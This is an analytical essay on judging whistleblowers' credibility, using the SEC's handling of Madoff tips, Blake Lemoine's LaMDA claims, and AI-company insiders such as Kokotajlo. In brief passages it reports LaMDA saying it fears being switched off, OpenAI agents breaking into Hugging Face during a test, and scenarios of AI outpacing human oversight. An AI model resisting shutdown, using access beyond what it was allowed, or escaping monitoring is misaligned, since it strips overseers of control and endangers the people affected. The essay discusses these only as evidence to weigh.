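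The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, then investigated his own agency's failure. His office searched about 3.7 million e-mails and questioned 122 people. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) reports six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008 and concludes that a competent investigation of any Ponzi scheme allegation would have uncovered the fraud.

The most detailed complaint came from Harry Markopolos, who worked at an investment firm in Boston until 2004 and had no connection with Madoff's firm. He sent the SEC versions of his analysis in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The last, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs.

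Markopolos had no access to Madoff's books and didn't need it for his argument. Madoff said that he bought shares and limited the risk with options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. His reported returns were far too steady for that strategy, and it would have required more options than he could realistically have bought. Employees of another financial firm reached a similar conclusion from public information, in e-mails that the SEC found in 2004. One of them reasoned that the options exchange was too small for the trades and that nobody could have been selling Madoff such quantities privately.

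Markopolos offered two explanations. He called it "unlikely" that Madoff was front-running, which means trading ahead of customers' orders with advance knowledge of them, and "highly likely" that he was running a Ponzi scheme. In a 2001 e-mail, now among the SEC's exhibits, Markopolos had mentioned his "great expertise" in derivatives, which include options, and offered to help at any hour.

The SEC's Boston office believed him. Its staff understood the analysis and wanted an investigation, but sent the case to New York because Madoff was there. The head of the Boston office took the unusual step of writing personally to his counterpart to stress that the case was important.

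In New York the complaint went to Simona Suh, a lawyer who had never worked on a Ponzi scheme. According to the transcript of her sworn interview, published by the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009), she recognised that the allegation was very serious but was concerned that Markopolos "was not an insider to the scheme" and had no personal knowledge of the fraud. As she understood it, he was mostly arguing that the returns were too good to be true.

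Her supervisor, Meaghan Cheung, was more dismissive. "I have some qualms about a self identified independent fraud analyst," she wrote in an e-mail quoted in Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009). Boston colleagues told her that Markopolos had very good sources but could be credulous, and that some of his earlier tips had led to good cases and others to nothing. When Suh asked about contacting the people named in Markopolos's report, Cheung was against it.

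Markopolos had also mentioned a bounty, a reward that the SEC could pay to informants. In testimony printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Kotz said that staff discounted Markopolos partly because they thought he only wanted money. Suh denied under oath that the bounty had affected her. Both accounts could be accurate, since she was one of several people on the case. Kotz pointed out that the suspicion made little sense, because Markopolos could have earned a bounty only for front-running, the explanation he had called unlikely.

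Suh's concern about personal knowledge deserves more sympathy than it usually gets. A prosecutor needs witnesses and records, and an outsider's inference is neither. But a regulator receiving a tip has to decide where to look, which takes much less evidence than a conviction. Even if only one in five of Markopolos's tips had been sound, the possibility of a fraud on this scale would have justified a few phone calls. Kotz's investigators asked the staff what else Markopolos could have given them short of a confession from Madoff, and Kotz told the senators that with a confession "we wouldn't need the SEC".

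Third parties held the decisive facts. Independent bodies keep records of share and options trades, and Kotz's office compared some of these records with Madoff's customer statements. On days when customers supposedly held $2 billion in options, the records showed none. The SEC could have learned this with one letter or phone call. In one examination, its staff drafted such a letter but never sent it because they thought the reply would take too long to read. In another inquiry, they learned that Madoff had held no options on a particular date but did not follow up.

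In *The SEC Madoff Investigation Report*, Varma suspected, probably correctly, that regulators are much better prepared for whistleblowers or "smoking gun" proof than for analysis. But Markopolos's position as an outsider can't be the whole reason the SEC failed to act on his warnings, because better-placed people failed as well. A respected hedge fund manager complained in 2003. A review published by the SEC (2009) found that the agency had mishandled both his complaint and the e-mails it found in 2004, although they came from "highly credible sources". In March 2008 somebody told the SEC chairman's office that Madoff kept two sets of records, one of them on a computer that he always carried. Markopolos had lacked this kind of inside information, but the tip achieved nothing either.

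The recipients' expertise seems to explain more. Markopolos persuaded the people in Boston who could follow his argument. Staff who can't assess an argument about options have to rely on the standing of the people involved, and Madoff's was far higher than Markopolos's. Madoff had served on SEC advisory committees, and he told junior examiners that he was on the shortlist to become the agency's next chairman. They accepted his implausible answers. Near and Miceli's point about relative power applies here even though Markopolos was never a member of the firm. The accused is usually the most senior insider, so an audience that trusts insiders will often trust the accused.

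### Blake Lemoine and the chatbot

Blake Lemoine had the access that Markopolos lacked. He was a software engineer at Google, and in 2021 he began testing its unreleased chatbot, LaMDA, for hateful or discriminatory language. After many conversations with it, he became convinced that it was sentient. He told his managers, who disagreed, and in June 2022 he told the Washington Post. Google suspended him for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him that July.

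Lemoine spoke under his own name, appeared sincere and lost his job over it. He also published a transcript he had edited, in which LaMDA described itself as a person who was afraid of being switched off. Most experts in AI and in the study of the mind still rejected his conclusion. Google said ethicists and engineers had reviewed his evidence and found that it didn't support him.

The experts had no need to doubt that LaMDA had produced the sentences he reported. But engineers had trained it to continue conversations plausibly, using enormous quantities of human writing, and people who write about themselves describe feelings and a fear of death. A chatbot trained this way would be likely to produce such sentences when asked about its inner life, whether or not it was sentient. The transcript's likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, and more transcripts of the same kind would not have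 helped.

Lemoine's access as a Google engineer gave him little more authority than an attentive outsider had on whether LaMDA was sentient. Once the transcript was public, a philosopher or a linguist could assess it as well as he could. His engineering experience was not the relevant expertise, which probably nobody had enough of, since scientists have no agreed test for sentience even in animals. He said his belief that LaMDA was sentient came from his religious convictions rather than from science. None of this proves that LaMDA felt nothing.

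The cases of Markopolos and Lemoine show why a listener should ask what a claim depends on before asking where the messenger works. Markopolos's claim depended on arithmetic and public facts about the options market, so working outside the firm was a weak reason to doubt him. Lemoine worked closely with the machine, but this added little to his credibility because his claim depended on a theory of what produces sentences about feelings. His position would have mattered a great deal if he had instead reported that Google had deleted the results of a safety test.

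### Believing insiders about AI

Many people argue that the public should believe AI researchers about the dangers of AI because they are building it. The reactions of Jacob Coxon's colleagues to his resignation are a good test of this argument, since several of them were much more senior than Coxon, who had been at Anthropic only a short time.

Fortune (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Hubinger wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. He added that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and is not clearly on track to get one.

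Outsiders should give these statements very different weight. Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment research, so he would almost certainly know if the company had such a plan. That makes him close to an ideal witness, and the company could answer him by publishing the plan. The 10% figure is a forecast about systems that don't exist yet and how governments, companies and billions of people will respond to them. Hubinger has thought about this more than most people, but he is predicting events he hasn't observed. The phrase "not clearly on track" falls in between, because it combines knowledge of the current research with a guess about how hard the remaining problems are.

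Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A confidential staff survey could check this observation about his colleagues, but it is less clear what the pattern implies about the danger. Senior employees may worry more because they know more, or because people who were already worried joined the company first and so had the most time to rise.

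Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that working at these companies improves people's judgement. In a post the day after Fortune's report, he accepted that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group of employees shared his views. But he called many of the staff, especially at Anthropic, out of touch, and wrote that people at the leading companies "operate with a religious energy". He argued that living in such an environment will distort anyone's understanding of technical progress.

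His evidence is thin, consisting of his own encounters and the agreement of friends who work elsewhere. Outsiders also have a culture of their own. Lambert acknowledges that he has a stake in the matter. He supports open models, which anyone can download and run, and he expects severe restrictions on the development of stronger ones if somebody deliberately uses an open model to hack a company. Still, the mechanism he describes is plausible, and it would affect forecasts much more than observations. An employee surrounded by people who expect catastrophe may gradually raise her estimate of the risk without learning anything new, but she is unlikely to misremember whether a test failed.

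Lambert himself gives the strongest reply. Many of these researchers bet on AI before almost anyone else, and he writes that they "have been right again and again" about its capabilities, more so than he could have been. A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute offers some independent support. Participants estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave it 2.3% on average, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists were much less wrong, but they also thought it improbable, and they did not necessarily work for the leading companies.

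A good record like this could have several causes, and not all of them make an insider's next forecast more reliable. Employees see models months before the public does. An engineer who predicts that AI will soon solve a certain kind of problem may already have seen it do so but not be free to say so. Outsiders should therefore take such near-term forecasts seriously. But insiders don't have this advantage when forecasting ten years ahead, because they haven't seen the models that will exist then.

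The successes may also be less independent than they look. Someone convinced in 2015 that larger neural networks would keep improving could have correctly predicted progress in translation, programming and mathematics. All three predictions would rest on the same idea. Their success would be good evidence for that idea, but only weak evidence that the person can judge questions unrelated to it, such as whether governments would shut down a dangerous system in time.

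It is also not always necessary to work inside a company to forecast well. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a widely admired prediction of how chatbots would develop, in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI and without access to its unreleased models. His success suggests that close attention to the trend, and a willingness to follow it to conclusions that sounded absurd, mattered more than access. A better test of whether access helps would be to have employees and outsiders record forecasts on the same day, on questions whose answers neither group could already have seen.

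Insiders have less claim to authority when they predict AI's effects on the world than when they predict what it can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked part-time at Google, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still train them a decade later. Hinton understood image recognition as well as anyone, but the demand for radiologists also depended on their other work, on liability and on how hospitals buy equipment.

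Lambert's technical disagreement with the insiders has the same form. Many of them expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the building of better AI, until progress becomes too fast for people to monitor. Lambert agrees that AI will speed up research but expects much smaller returns, because AI's abilities are very uneven and people still have to make decisions and allocate computing power. He calls this "lossy self-improvement". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. A reader replied under Lambert's post that this showed a substantial risk of losing control without any self-improvement. Because that reply relies on a public event, an outsider can assess it without deferring to anyone.

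A forecast of extinction can be broken into steps to see how much of it rests on the knowledge that insiders really have. Suppose that an insider thinks there is an 80% chance of AI far beyond human ability within ten years, a 40% chance that people would then lose control of it, and a 35% chance that this would kill everyone. Multiplying these gives 11%. An outsider puts the same three chances at 40%, 10% and 10%, which gives 0.4%. (The numbers are invented, and Hubinger did not derive his estimate this way.)

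Now suppose the outsider adopts the insider's 80% because of his record on AI capabilities. Her estimate doubles, but only to 0.8%, and the insider's is still about fourteen times as high. Almost all of the remaining disagreement concerns control and its consequences, on which the insider has no comparable record. To move her further, he would have to explain why control is likely to fail, or report something he has seen existing models do. She could then examine the argument or ask for the test results, just as the SEC's staff could have checked Markopolos's 30 warning signs.

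## Financial interest: what it shows to lose or gain money by speaking

Most people who hear a warning can't check the evidence behind it, so they look at what the speaker stands to gain or lose by giving it. A financial interest is easier to observe than a motive, but it can mislead, as it did the SEC staff who thought Harry Markopolos only wanted a bounty.

### Arguing against one's own interest

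Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, gave people a newspaper interview about how much power the courts should have. Some read that the speaker was a habitual criminal, others that he was a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, which would have suited him. When he argued for stronger courts, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor.

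The criminal was equally disreputable in both interviews, and only the direction of his interest differed. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*, a textbook chapter on persuasion, gives the usual explanation, which is that people trust speakers who have nothing to gain. The criminal who asked for stronger courts also had something to lose. He would probably have asked for weaker courts whatever the courts were like, so that request had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Self-interest doesn't explain a request for stronger courts, and the obvious alternative is that he believed what he said.

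*Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, 1978) reports a later experiment on whether listeners reason this way. Participants were told about a town whose main industry was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal drastically and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. Some participants learned that he had previously worked with environmental interests, others that he had worked with industry. In some versions he spoke to company workers, and in others to environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

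The lawyer was less persuasive when his past or his audience could explain his position, but for different reasons. Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, calls the effect of his past a knowledge bias and the effect of his audience a reporting bias. Listeners thought a lawyer with an environmental background meant what he said but saw the facts from one side. They thought a lawyer who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear was insincere.

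Money can lead a person to misreport what she believes (reporting bias) or can distort the belief itself (knowledge bias). An engineer who owns shares in her company may call its product safe while privately doubting it, or she may persuade herself that it is safe. Giving up the shares removes her reason to lie, but it doesn't correct a one-sided view that she formed for other reasons. An employee who joined an AI company because he already expected a catastrophe has the same knowledge bias after he resigns as before.

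Wood's review of earlier studies found that speakers who took an unexpected position generally seemed more honest and more expert, and persuaded more people, though the effect did not always appear. In one study by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who took the expected position lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as one readers knew nothing about. An obvious interest may therefore do less damage than a whistleblower's critics hope. But *The Demise of Trust*, a 2025 book chapter, summarises the research as showing that a source who benefits from agreement generally seems less credible, even if they are an expert.

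Wood also expected an exception when people strongly disagree with a message. They may refuse to accept that the facts led the speaker to say it, even when self-interest doesn't explain it. A listener who thinks that AI catastrophe is absurd would then look for, and could usually find, a hidden motive in someone who gave up a fortune to warn of it.

### When a sacrifice separates the sincere from the insincere

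Economists have a precise version of this idea, which Michael Spence set out in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). A costly signal is an act that an insincere person would find too expensive to imitate. For a whistleblower, the condition is:

gain to an insincere speaker < cost of speaking < most that a sincere speaker would give up

Suppose an insincere engineer could make $300,000 from a book and speaking fees if people believed the warning, while a sincere one would give up as much as $1 million to warn the public.

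| Cost of speaking | Insincere engineer | Sincere engineer | What the listener learns about sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | speaks | speaks | nothing |
| $600,000 | stays silent | speaks | the speaker is sincere |
| $1.5 million | stays silent | stays silent | nothing, because nobody speaks |

The last row matters for employers because a company that can raise the cost of speaking to $1.5 million silences honest critics along with dishonest ones.

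Real people differ too much for a financial sacrifice to separate the sincere from the insincere completely, but partial separation is still useful. In the earlier example, a listener thought there was a one-in-five chance that an engineer was insincere, so her warning multiplied the odds of danger by only 3.6. Suppose that 10% of sincere engineers and 0.5% of insincere ones would give up $600,000 to speak. If she gives it up, the odds that she is sincere rise from 4:1 to 80:1. Her warning then multiplies the odds of danger by 9, and a listener who started with a 2% estimate of danger should move to about 16% instead of 7%.

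If she keeps her money, the odds that she is sincere fall only to about 3.6 to 1, because most sincere people would have kept it too. So it is a mistake to treat an employee as a fraud because she still owns her shares. Keeping them mostly means that the listener has one less reason to trust her.

The arithmetic also shows the limit of sacrifice as evidence. An engineer known to be honest would have a ratio of 10, because honest engineers sometimes raise false alarms. Giving up $600,000 gets her to 9, and no larger sacrifice could get her past 10. To persuade the listener further, she would need a better test of the system. Blake Lemoine's dismissal by Google made him look more sincere but did not make his chatbot transcript better evidence. People have ruined themselves for beliefs that contradict each other, so some of those beliefs must have been wrong.

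Several things make the condition hard to apply. What matters is the loss the speaker expected when she decided to speak, so a $2 million stake with a one-in-four chance of forfeiture counts as about $500,000. Losing that much is a smaller sacrifice for someone with $50 million in the bank. The speaker may also gain fame, a job with an organisation that shares her views, or the admiration of friends, all of which are hard for a listener to value.

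A financial sacrifice can rule out greed as a whistleblower's motive, but a grudge is harder to exclude. An employee who hates her former manager might happily pay $600,000 to embarrass him.

It also matters which money the person gave up. Technology companies pay employees partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. Anyone who resigns loses their unvested shares, even if they leave for a better job, so unvested shares such as Jacob Coxon's are a somewhat ambiguous sacrifice. Vested shares are pay the employee has already earned, and leaving does not normally put them at risk.

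### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 forecast of chatbots had impressed many people in the field, worked at OpenAI on governance and on predicting the course of AI. He resigned in April 2024. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, said he left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and because he wanted to speak more freely about the industry.

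OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. On May 17, 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the agreement banned criticism for life and that a former employee would break it even by admitting that it existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

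Kokotajlo refused to sign even though he stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. He said that was about 85% of his family's net worth.

This nearly meets the condition for a costly signal. To profit from a false warning, he would have had to expect criticizing OpenAI to bring him more than $2 million, and in the spring of 2024 it was hard to see who would pay that. He may still have acted out of a grudge, as anyone who leaves an employer unhappily might, but his willingness to give up 85% of his family's wealth makes that less likely.

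The day after Vox's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never used the provision and that he had not known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). If OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares, Kokotajlo was less likely to lose his than the paperwork implied. But he had only the paperwork to go on, and his sincerity shows in what he expected to lose.

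Soon after the reply, Vox published more on the matter. Business Insider's *documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured departing employees over equity* (2024) explained that the threat was so effective because technology workers often accept lower salaries in exchange for shares, which can make up most of their pay. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a summary of Vox's second report, describes a former employee who declined to sign the first version and found a lawyer. The company then stopped saying that it could cancel his equity and said that it could prevent him from selling it. This conceded little, because OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, and an owner excluded from the company's occasional sales might have had no way to turn them into money.

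Within a week of the first report, OpenAI said it was changing its documents and releasing former employees from their promises not to criticise it, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them.

OpenAI probably retreated quickly more because of the kind of complaint it faced than because of Kokotajlo's sacrifice. Reporters had the contracts, the practice was embarrassing, and the company lost little by ending it. His larger warning, that OpenAI would not behave responsibly as its systems became more powerful, was a forecast, and it produced no comparable change. His refusal to sign did leave him free to criticise the company in public, which colleagues who had signed could not do until OpenAI released them. He still had a duty to keep its secrets, so he could share opinions more freely than evidence.

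He used that freedom often. In June 2024 he was one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. That August he told a reporter that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). The company could have answered this observation with its own staff list.

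*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how AI might overtake people within a few years, and Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) made a recommendation rather than a prediction, presenting a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years. In September 2026, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate all AI research by the end of 2028.

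Nobody can say how much of this influence came from his willingness to give up the $2 million. His record as a forecaster would have won him some attention anyway, and other people left OpenAI over safety without becoming well known. Giving up the money probably helped most at the start, when a journalist or a senator's assistant had to decide whether to spend an hour talking to him.

Kokotajlo's willingness to risk his savings in 2024 is evidence of his honesty, but it can't show whether his forecasts are right. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, recorded a conversation between Kokotajlo and another researcher, Ege Erdil, about whether AI progress would accelerate so much that AI became more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Both may be sincere, and a listener can't settle a question about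 computing power and algorithms by considering who risked his savings.

Sacrifice might even make a forecaster slightly worse, because a belief on which he has staked most of his wealth and his career is painful to give up. Kokotajlo shows no sign of this, and he publishes updates to his predicted dates. *AI 2027* carries a later note that 2027 was only the most likely single year, and that its writers' median estimates were somewhat later.

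### Paying people to speak

American law also lets some whistleblowers profit. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue companies that have defrauded the government and keep part of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. If financial interest made a report worthless, most of these lawsuits would be baseless.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and a reward is therefore often available, employees exposed about 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

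Factors other than money may explain some of that difference. Medical fraud often involves false bills, which many clerks and nurses can see, whereas only a few people in the finance department may know that a company has invented revenue. The study also includes only frauds that somebody exposed, so it shows who came forward first, not how many extra frauds the rewards uncovered. Still, a threefold gap is large, and Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the rewards had encouraged frivolous lawsuits.

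The SEC has run its own reward programme since the financial crisis. When the penalties it collects in a case exceed $1 million, it pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of them. In its 2023 financial year it awarded nearly $600 million, including a single award of $279 million. In 2024 it awarded about $255 million to 47 people, an average of more than $5 million each. It made fewer than one award for every 500 tips that year, partly because two people had sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips. Excluding their tips, the rate was about one in 230.

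Reward programmes that pay only people whose information leads to a penalty avoid most of the problem of insincerity. Suppose an award is $2 million, and a true tip has a 1 in 10 chance of earning it while a false one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The true tip is then worth $200,000 on average and the false one $2,000. Such a reward attracts greedy people, but mostly those with something true to report. A book contract is different because a publisher may pay just as much for a false story that readers believe.

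It is less clear whether listeners make this distinction. Experiments on rewards have mostly measured whether people report, not whether anyone believes them. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) found that money made participants in a laboratory more likely to report and did little to weaken their concern for what others would think of them. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) comes closer to the question of belief. In its experiment, workers could gain protection from dismissal by reporting their employer. When protection was easy to get, workers made more true reports but also more false ones, and the false ones weakened prosecutors' incentive to investigate. Requiring facts for protection, rather than a mere belief in wrongdoing, reduced the problem.

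That experiment concerned job protection, but the same reasoning applies to cash. Benefits that anyone can claim make every report less informative, including the honest ones. The loss is smaller when the recipient can easily check the report. For example, an SEC lawyer holding a set of false accounts has little reason to care whether the person who sent them wants money.

Whistleblowers' motives are also usually mixed, and wanting money does not exclude wanting to stop the harm. Beri and Baker found an apparently moral motive in at least 87% of their 30 famous cases and a financial one in 27%, even though rewards were rarely available. They cite a study of people who sued drug companies under the False Claims Act and could expect a share of the money. The three leading motives in that group were integrity, justice and altruism. Whistleblowers have a reason to describe themselves that way,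 which Beri and Baker tried to correct for by comparing several accounts of each case, but nobody can observe a motive directly.

Beri and Baker recommend similar rewards for AI whistleblowers, paid as a percentage of any penalty that results from the tip. This could work for an employee who knows that her company has broken a rule and hidden it. But the sums would be small at current penalties. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The law doesn't offer whistleblowers a share, but even 30% would come to no more than $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo had at stake.

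Rewards work much less well for forecasts. Correctly predicting a catastrophe doesn't produce money for the whistleblower to share, and if her warning prevents the catastrophe, there is no penalty to take a share from. A government could pay for forecasts that seemed persuasive at the time, but then people could profit from persuasive warnings that were false.

### Whether warnings about AI are marketing

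Many critics suspect that people at AI companies already profit from their warnings. In their view, an engineer who says that her company's product might end the world is also implying that it is astonishingly powerful, which attracts investors and raises the company's value now, even though the danger lies in the future. Talk of catastrophe may also draw attention away from more ordinary complaints about existing products, or lead to regulation that only large companies can afford to follow.

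The objection is stronger for some speakers than others. Suppose a frightening interview raises a company's value by 0.1%. An executive who owns $5 billion of its shares gains $5 million. An engineer who owns $2 million of them gains $2,000, and risks her job if her managers dislike the interview. Executives may therefore have a financial reason to exaggerate, but an ordinary employee would take a large personal risk for a benefit that goes almost entirely to other people.

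The content of the warning matters as well. Kokotajlo's claim that AI may soon automate AI research would encourage an investor who believed it, although he made it as a critic who wants governments to intervene. His claim that the companies can't be trusted with such systems would discourage the same investor. Marketing is likely to consist mostly of claims that encourage investors, so it is reasonable to be suspicious of an employee who dwells on how capable the next model will be and never mentions a particular failure by her own company.

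Other evidence would support the objection. Internal messages might show communications staff timing warnings to coincide with a product launch or fundraising round. Employees might talk about danger more when they are about to sell shares. If a company is publicly traded, researchers could check whether its share price rises in the days after a warning, although they would have to exclude warnings that came with news of a better model. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 brought the company a great deal of publicity, and the feared misuse did not appear. Marketing and sincere caution explain the decision equally well, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

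OpenAI's exit agreements are evidence against the objection. A company that saw its former employees' warnings as free advertising would have had no reason to threaten their savings to keep them quiet. But the agreements covered every kind of criticism, and a company can promote its own carefully worded warnings while suppressing accusations from people it doesn't control. The agreements are therefore good evidence that Kokotajlo's criticism was unwelcome, but much weaker evidence of what executives intend when they give interviews.

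Some warnings about AI come from people with no stake in the companies, and some call for measures that would cost the companies money. Both are evidence against the view that the warnings are marketing. An employee who wants her employer to stop training larger models is asking for something likely to reduce the value of her own shares. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that design better machines in 1965, when nobody had shares in a company building them, so the worry did not begin as marketing, although a company might still find it useful.

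Even a listener convinced that a warning is marketing should only disregard it, not take it as a sign that the danger is small. House fires are a real danger even though smoke alarm manufacturers profit from the fear of them.

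## Being named: what anonymity protects and what it costs

Listeners need to know who a whistleblower is before they can ask what he gave up or stands to gain. But many insiders withhold their names because they could lose their jobs for speaking openly. An anonymous source is known to nobody else, like the writer of an unsigned letter to a regulator. A confidential source gives a name to the recipient but not to the public. Most "anonymous sources" in newspapers are confidential, since the reporter knows who they are.

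| What a listener wants to know | Named source | Confidential source | Anonymous source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing: could she have seen this? | Anyone can look into her job | The recipient can check, and the public has to trust the recipient | Only the message itself can suggest an answer |
| Motive: does she gain from it, or hold a grudge? | Critics can look for shares, disputes and new employers | The recipient can ask | Nobody can find out |
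| Consistency: has she said otherwise, and does she stand by it? | Anyone can compare her public statements | The recipient can interview her again | Only if she writes again |

These gaps reduce how much a warning should change a listener's belief. The engineer's warning had a likelihood ratio of 3.6 after allowing for her possible insincerity. If the same warning arrived unsigned, and the listener thought a prankster or a rival was as likely to have written it as an honest engineer, the ratio would fall to 1.8. A listener who first put the probability of the danger at 2% should then raise it to just under 4%, instead of 7%. If the writer can answer a question that only an insider could, the listener can rule out most pranksters.

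Anonymity weakens a forecast much more than it weakens an observation that the recipient can check. If an unsigned note gives the location of a failed test's results, an inspector can check them, and it hardly matters who wrote the note. A forecast can't be checked this way, so the recipient needs to know the forecaster's expertise and record. An unsigned forecast is therefore worth very little unless the writer gives reasons that the recipient can judge for herself.

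Withholding a name also removes two possible motives for lying, since an unknown source gains no fame or book contract. Facebook answered Frances Haugen partly by pointing out how junior she had been, which it could not have done with someone it couldn't identify. But a person who signs a warning accepts the risk of retaliation, which can be evidence that they are sincere. An anonymous writer gives no such evidence and has no reputation to lose if the warning is false.

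### How investigators treat anonymous reports

In 2010 an experiment by the accounting researchers James Hunton and Jacob Rose attracted press coverage because it seemed to show that companies neglect anonymous reports. According to the University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010), 83 experienced audit committee members (directors who oversee a company's accounts) judged an allegation against senior executives. They supposedly found it less credible when it was anonymous, and often chose not to investigate. The effect was supposedly stronger when the allegation threatened their own reputations.

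The journal retracted the paper in 2015, according to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015). Hunton's university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies. He had also generated the data for this one and, when asked, did not provide evidence that they were valid. Rose requested the retraction after reading the university's findings. The conclusion may still be true, but the experiment is not evidence for it.

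A later experiment without Hunton as an author, *Chief audit executives' evaluations of whistle-blowing allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012), gave reports of false accounting to the heads of companies' internal audit departments and their deputies. Some reports came from a named source and others from an anonymous one. The wrongdoers had either found a way around the company's financial controls or exploited serious weaknesses in them, which reflected badly on the auditors themselves.

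The auditors rated anonymous reports as significantly less credible. They also found reports less credible when these reflected badly on their own departments, yet they assigned more resources to investigating them. An auditor who doubts a report may still investigate it because wrongly dismissing it could have such serious consequences. But people may also behave more responsibly in an experiment than when their own jobs are at risk.

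The wider experimental evidence is more limited than it may appear. A summary published by the IIA, a professional body for internal auditors, cites two sources for the claim that people find anonymous messages less credible: a 2007 study by Rains and an earlier paper by Hunton and Rose.

Even a sound experiment of this kind measures only how much people discount anonymous reports. Whether they are right to do so depends on how often such reports are true. The largest set of figures comes from NAVEX, which sells systems for reporting and managing complaints at work. *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Investigators found 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones to be at least partly correct. The gap has been about the same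 since 2022.

A named report had an even chance of being substantiated, and an anonymous one had about a one-in-three chance. This difference supports giving anonymous reports somewhat less weight, but a one-in-three chance of being right is far too high to justify ignoring a serious allegation. Suppose an organisation matching these medians receives 100 reports that it can resolve. It would substantiate about 22 of the 45 named reports and 19 of the 55 anonymous ones. If it stopped accepting anonymous reports and none of the anonymous reporters gave their names instead, it would lose nearly half of the reports it would have substantiated.

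Two things make the gap hard to interpret. Investigators may put less effort into confirming anonymous reports if they expect less of them. NAVEX also excludes cases that investigators closed for lack of information. These are probably more often anonymous, because investigators can't easily ask an unknown person for more detail. At the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system after filing. Counting the excluded cases as unconfirmed would probably widen the gap.

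Anonymous reports also tend to be about different subjects from named ones. Only 7% of reports about an imminent threat to people, animals or property were anonymous, and investigators substantiated 83% of all reports in that category. For discrimination, 40% of reports were anonymous, and investigators substantiated 32% of all discrimination reports. Some of the gap in substantiation rates between named and anonymous reports must come from this difference in subject, since discrimination is harder to prove whoever reports it. Online reports were more often anonymous than telephone reports, yet investigators substantiated a larger share of them, perhaps because people who write have more time to set out the details.

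NAVEX has a commercial interest in showing that reporting systems work, and its figures describe its own customers. The reports also mostly concern workplace problems such as rudeness, unfair treatment or misuse of company property, so they are weak evidence of how often an anonymous forecast of a catastrophe would prove correct.

### The Right to Warn letter

Daniel Kokotajlo helped to organise *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter of June 2024. Of its 13 signers, seven gave their names and six stayed anonymous. All six anonymous signers came from OpenAI, and four still worked there. Of the named signers, only Neel Nanda was a current employee, at Google DeepMind. Five of the others had left OpenAI and one had left Google DeepMind.

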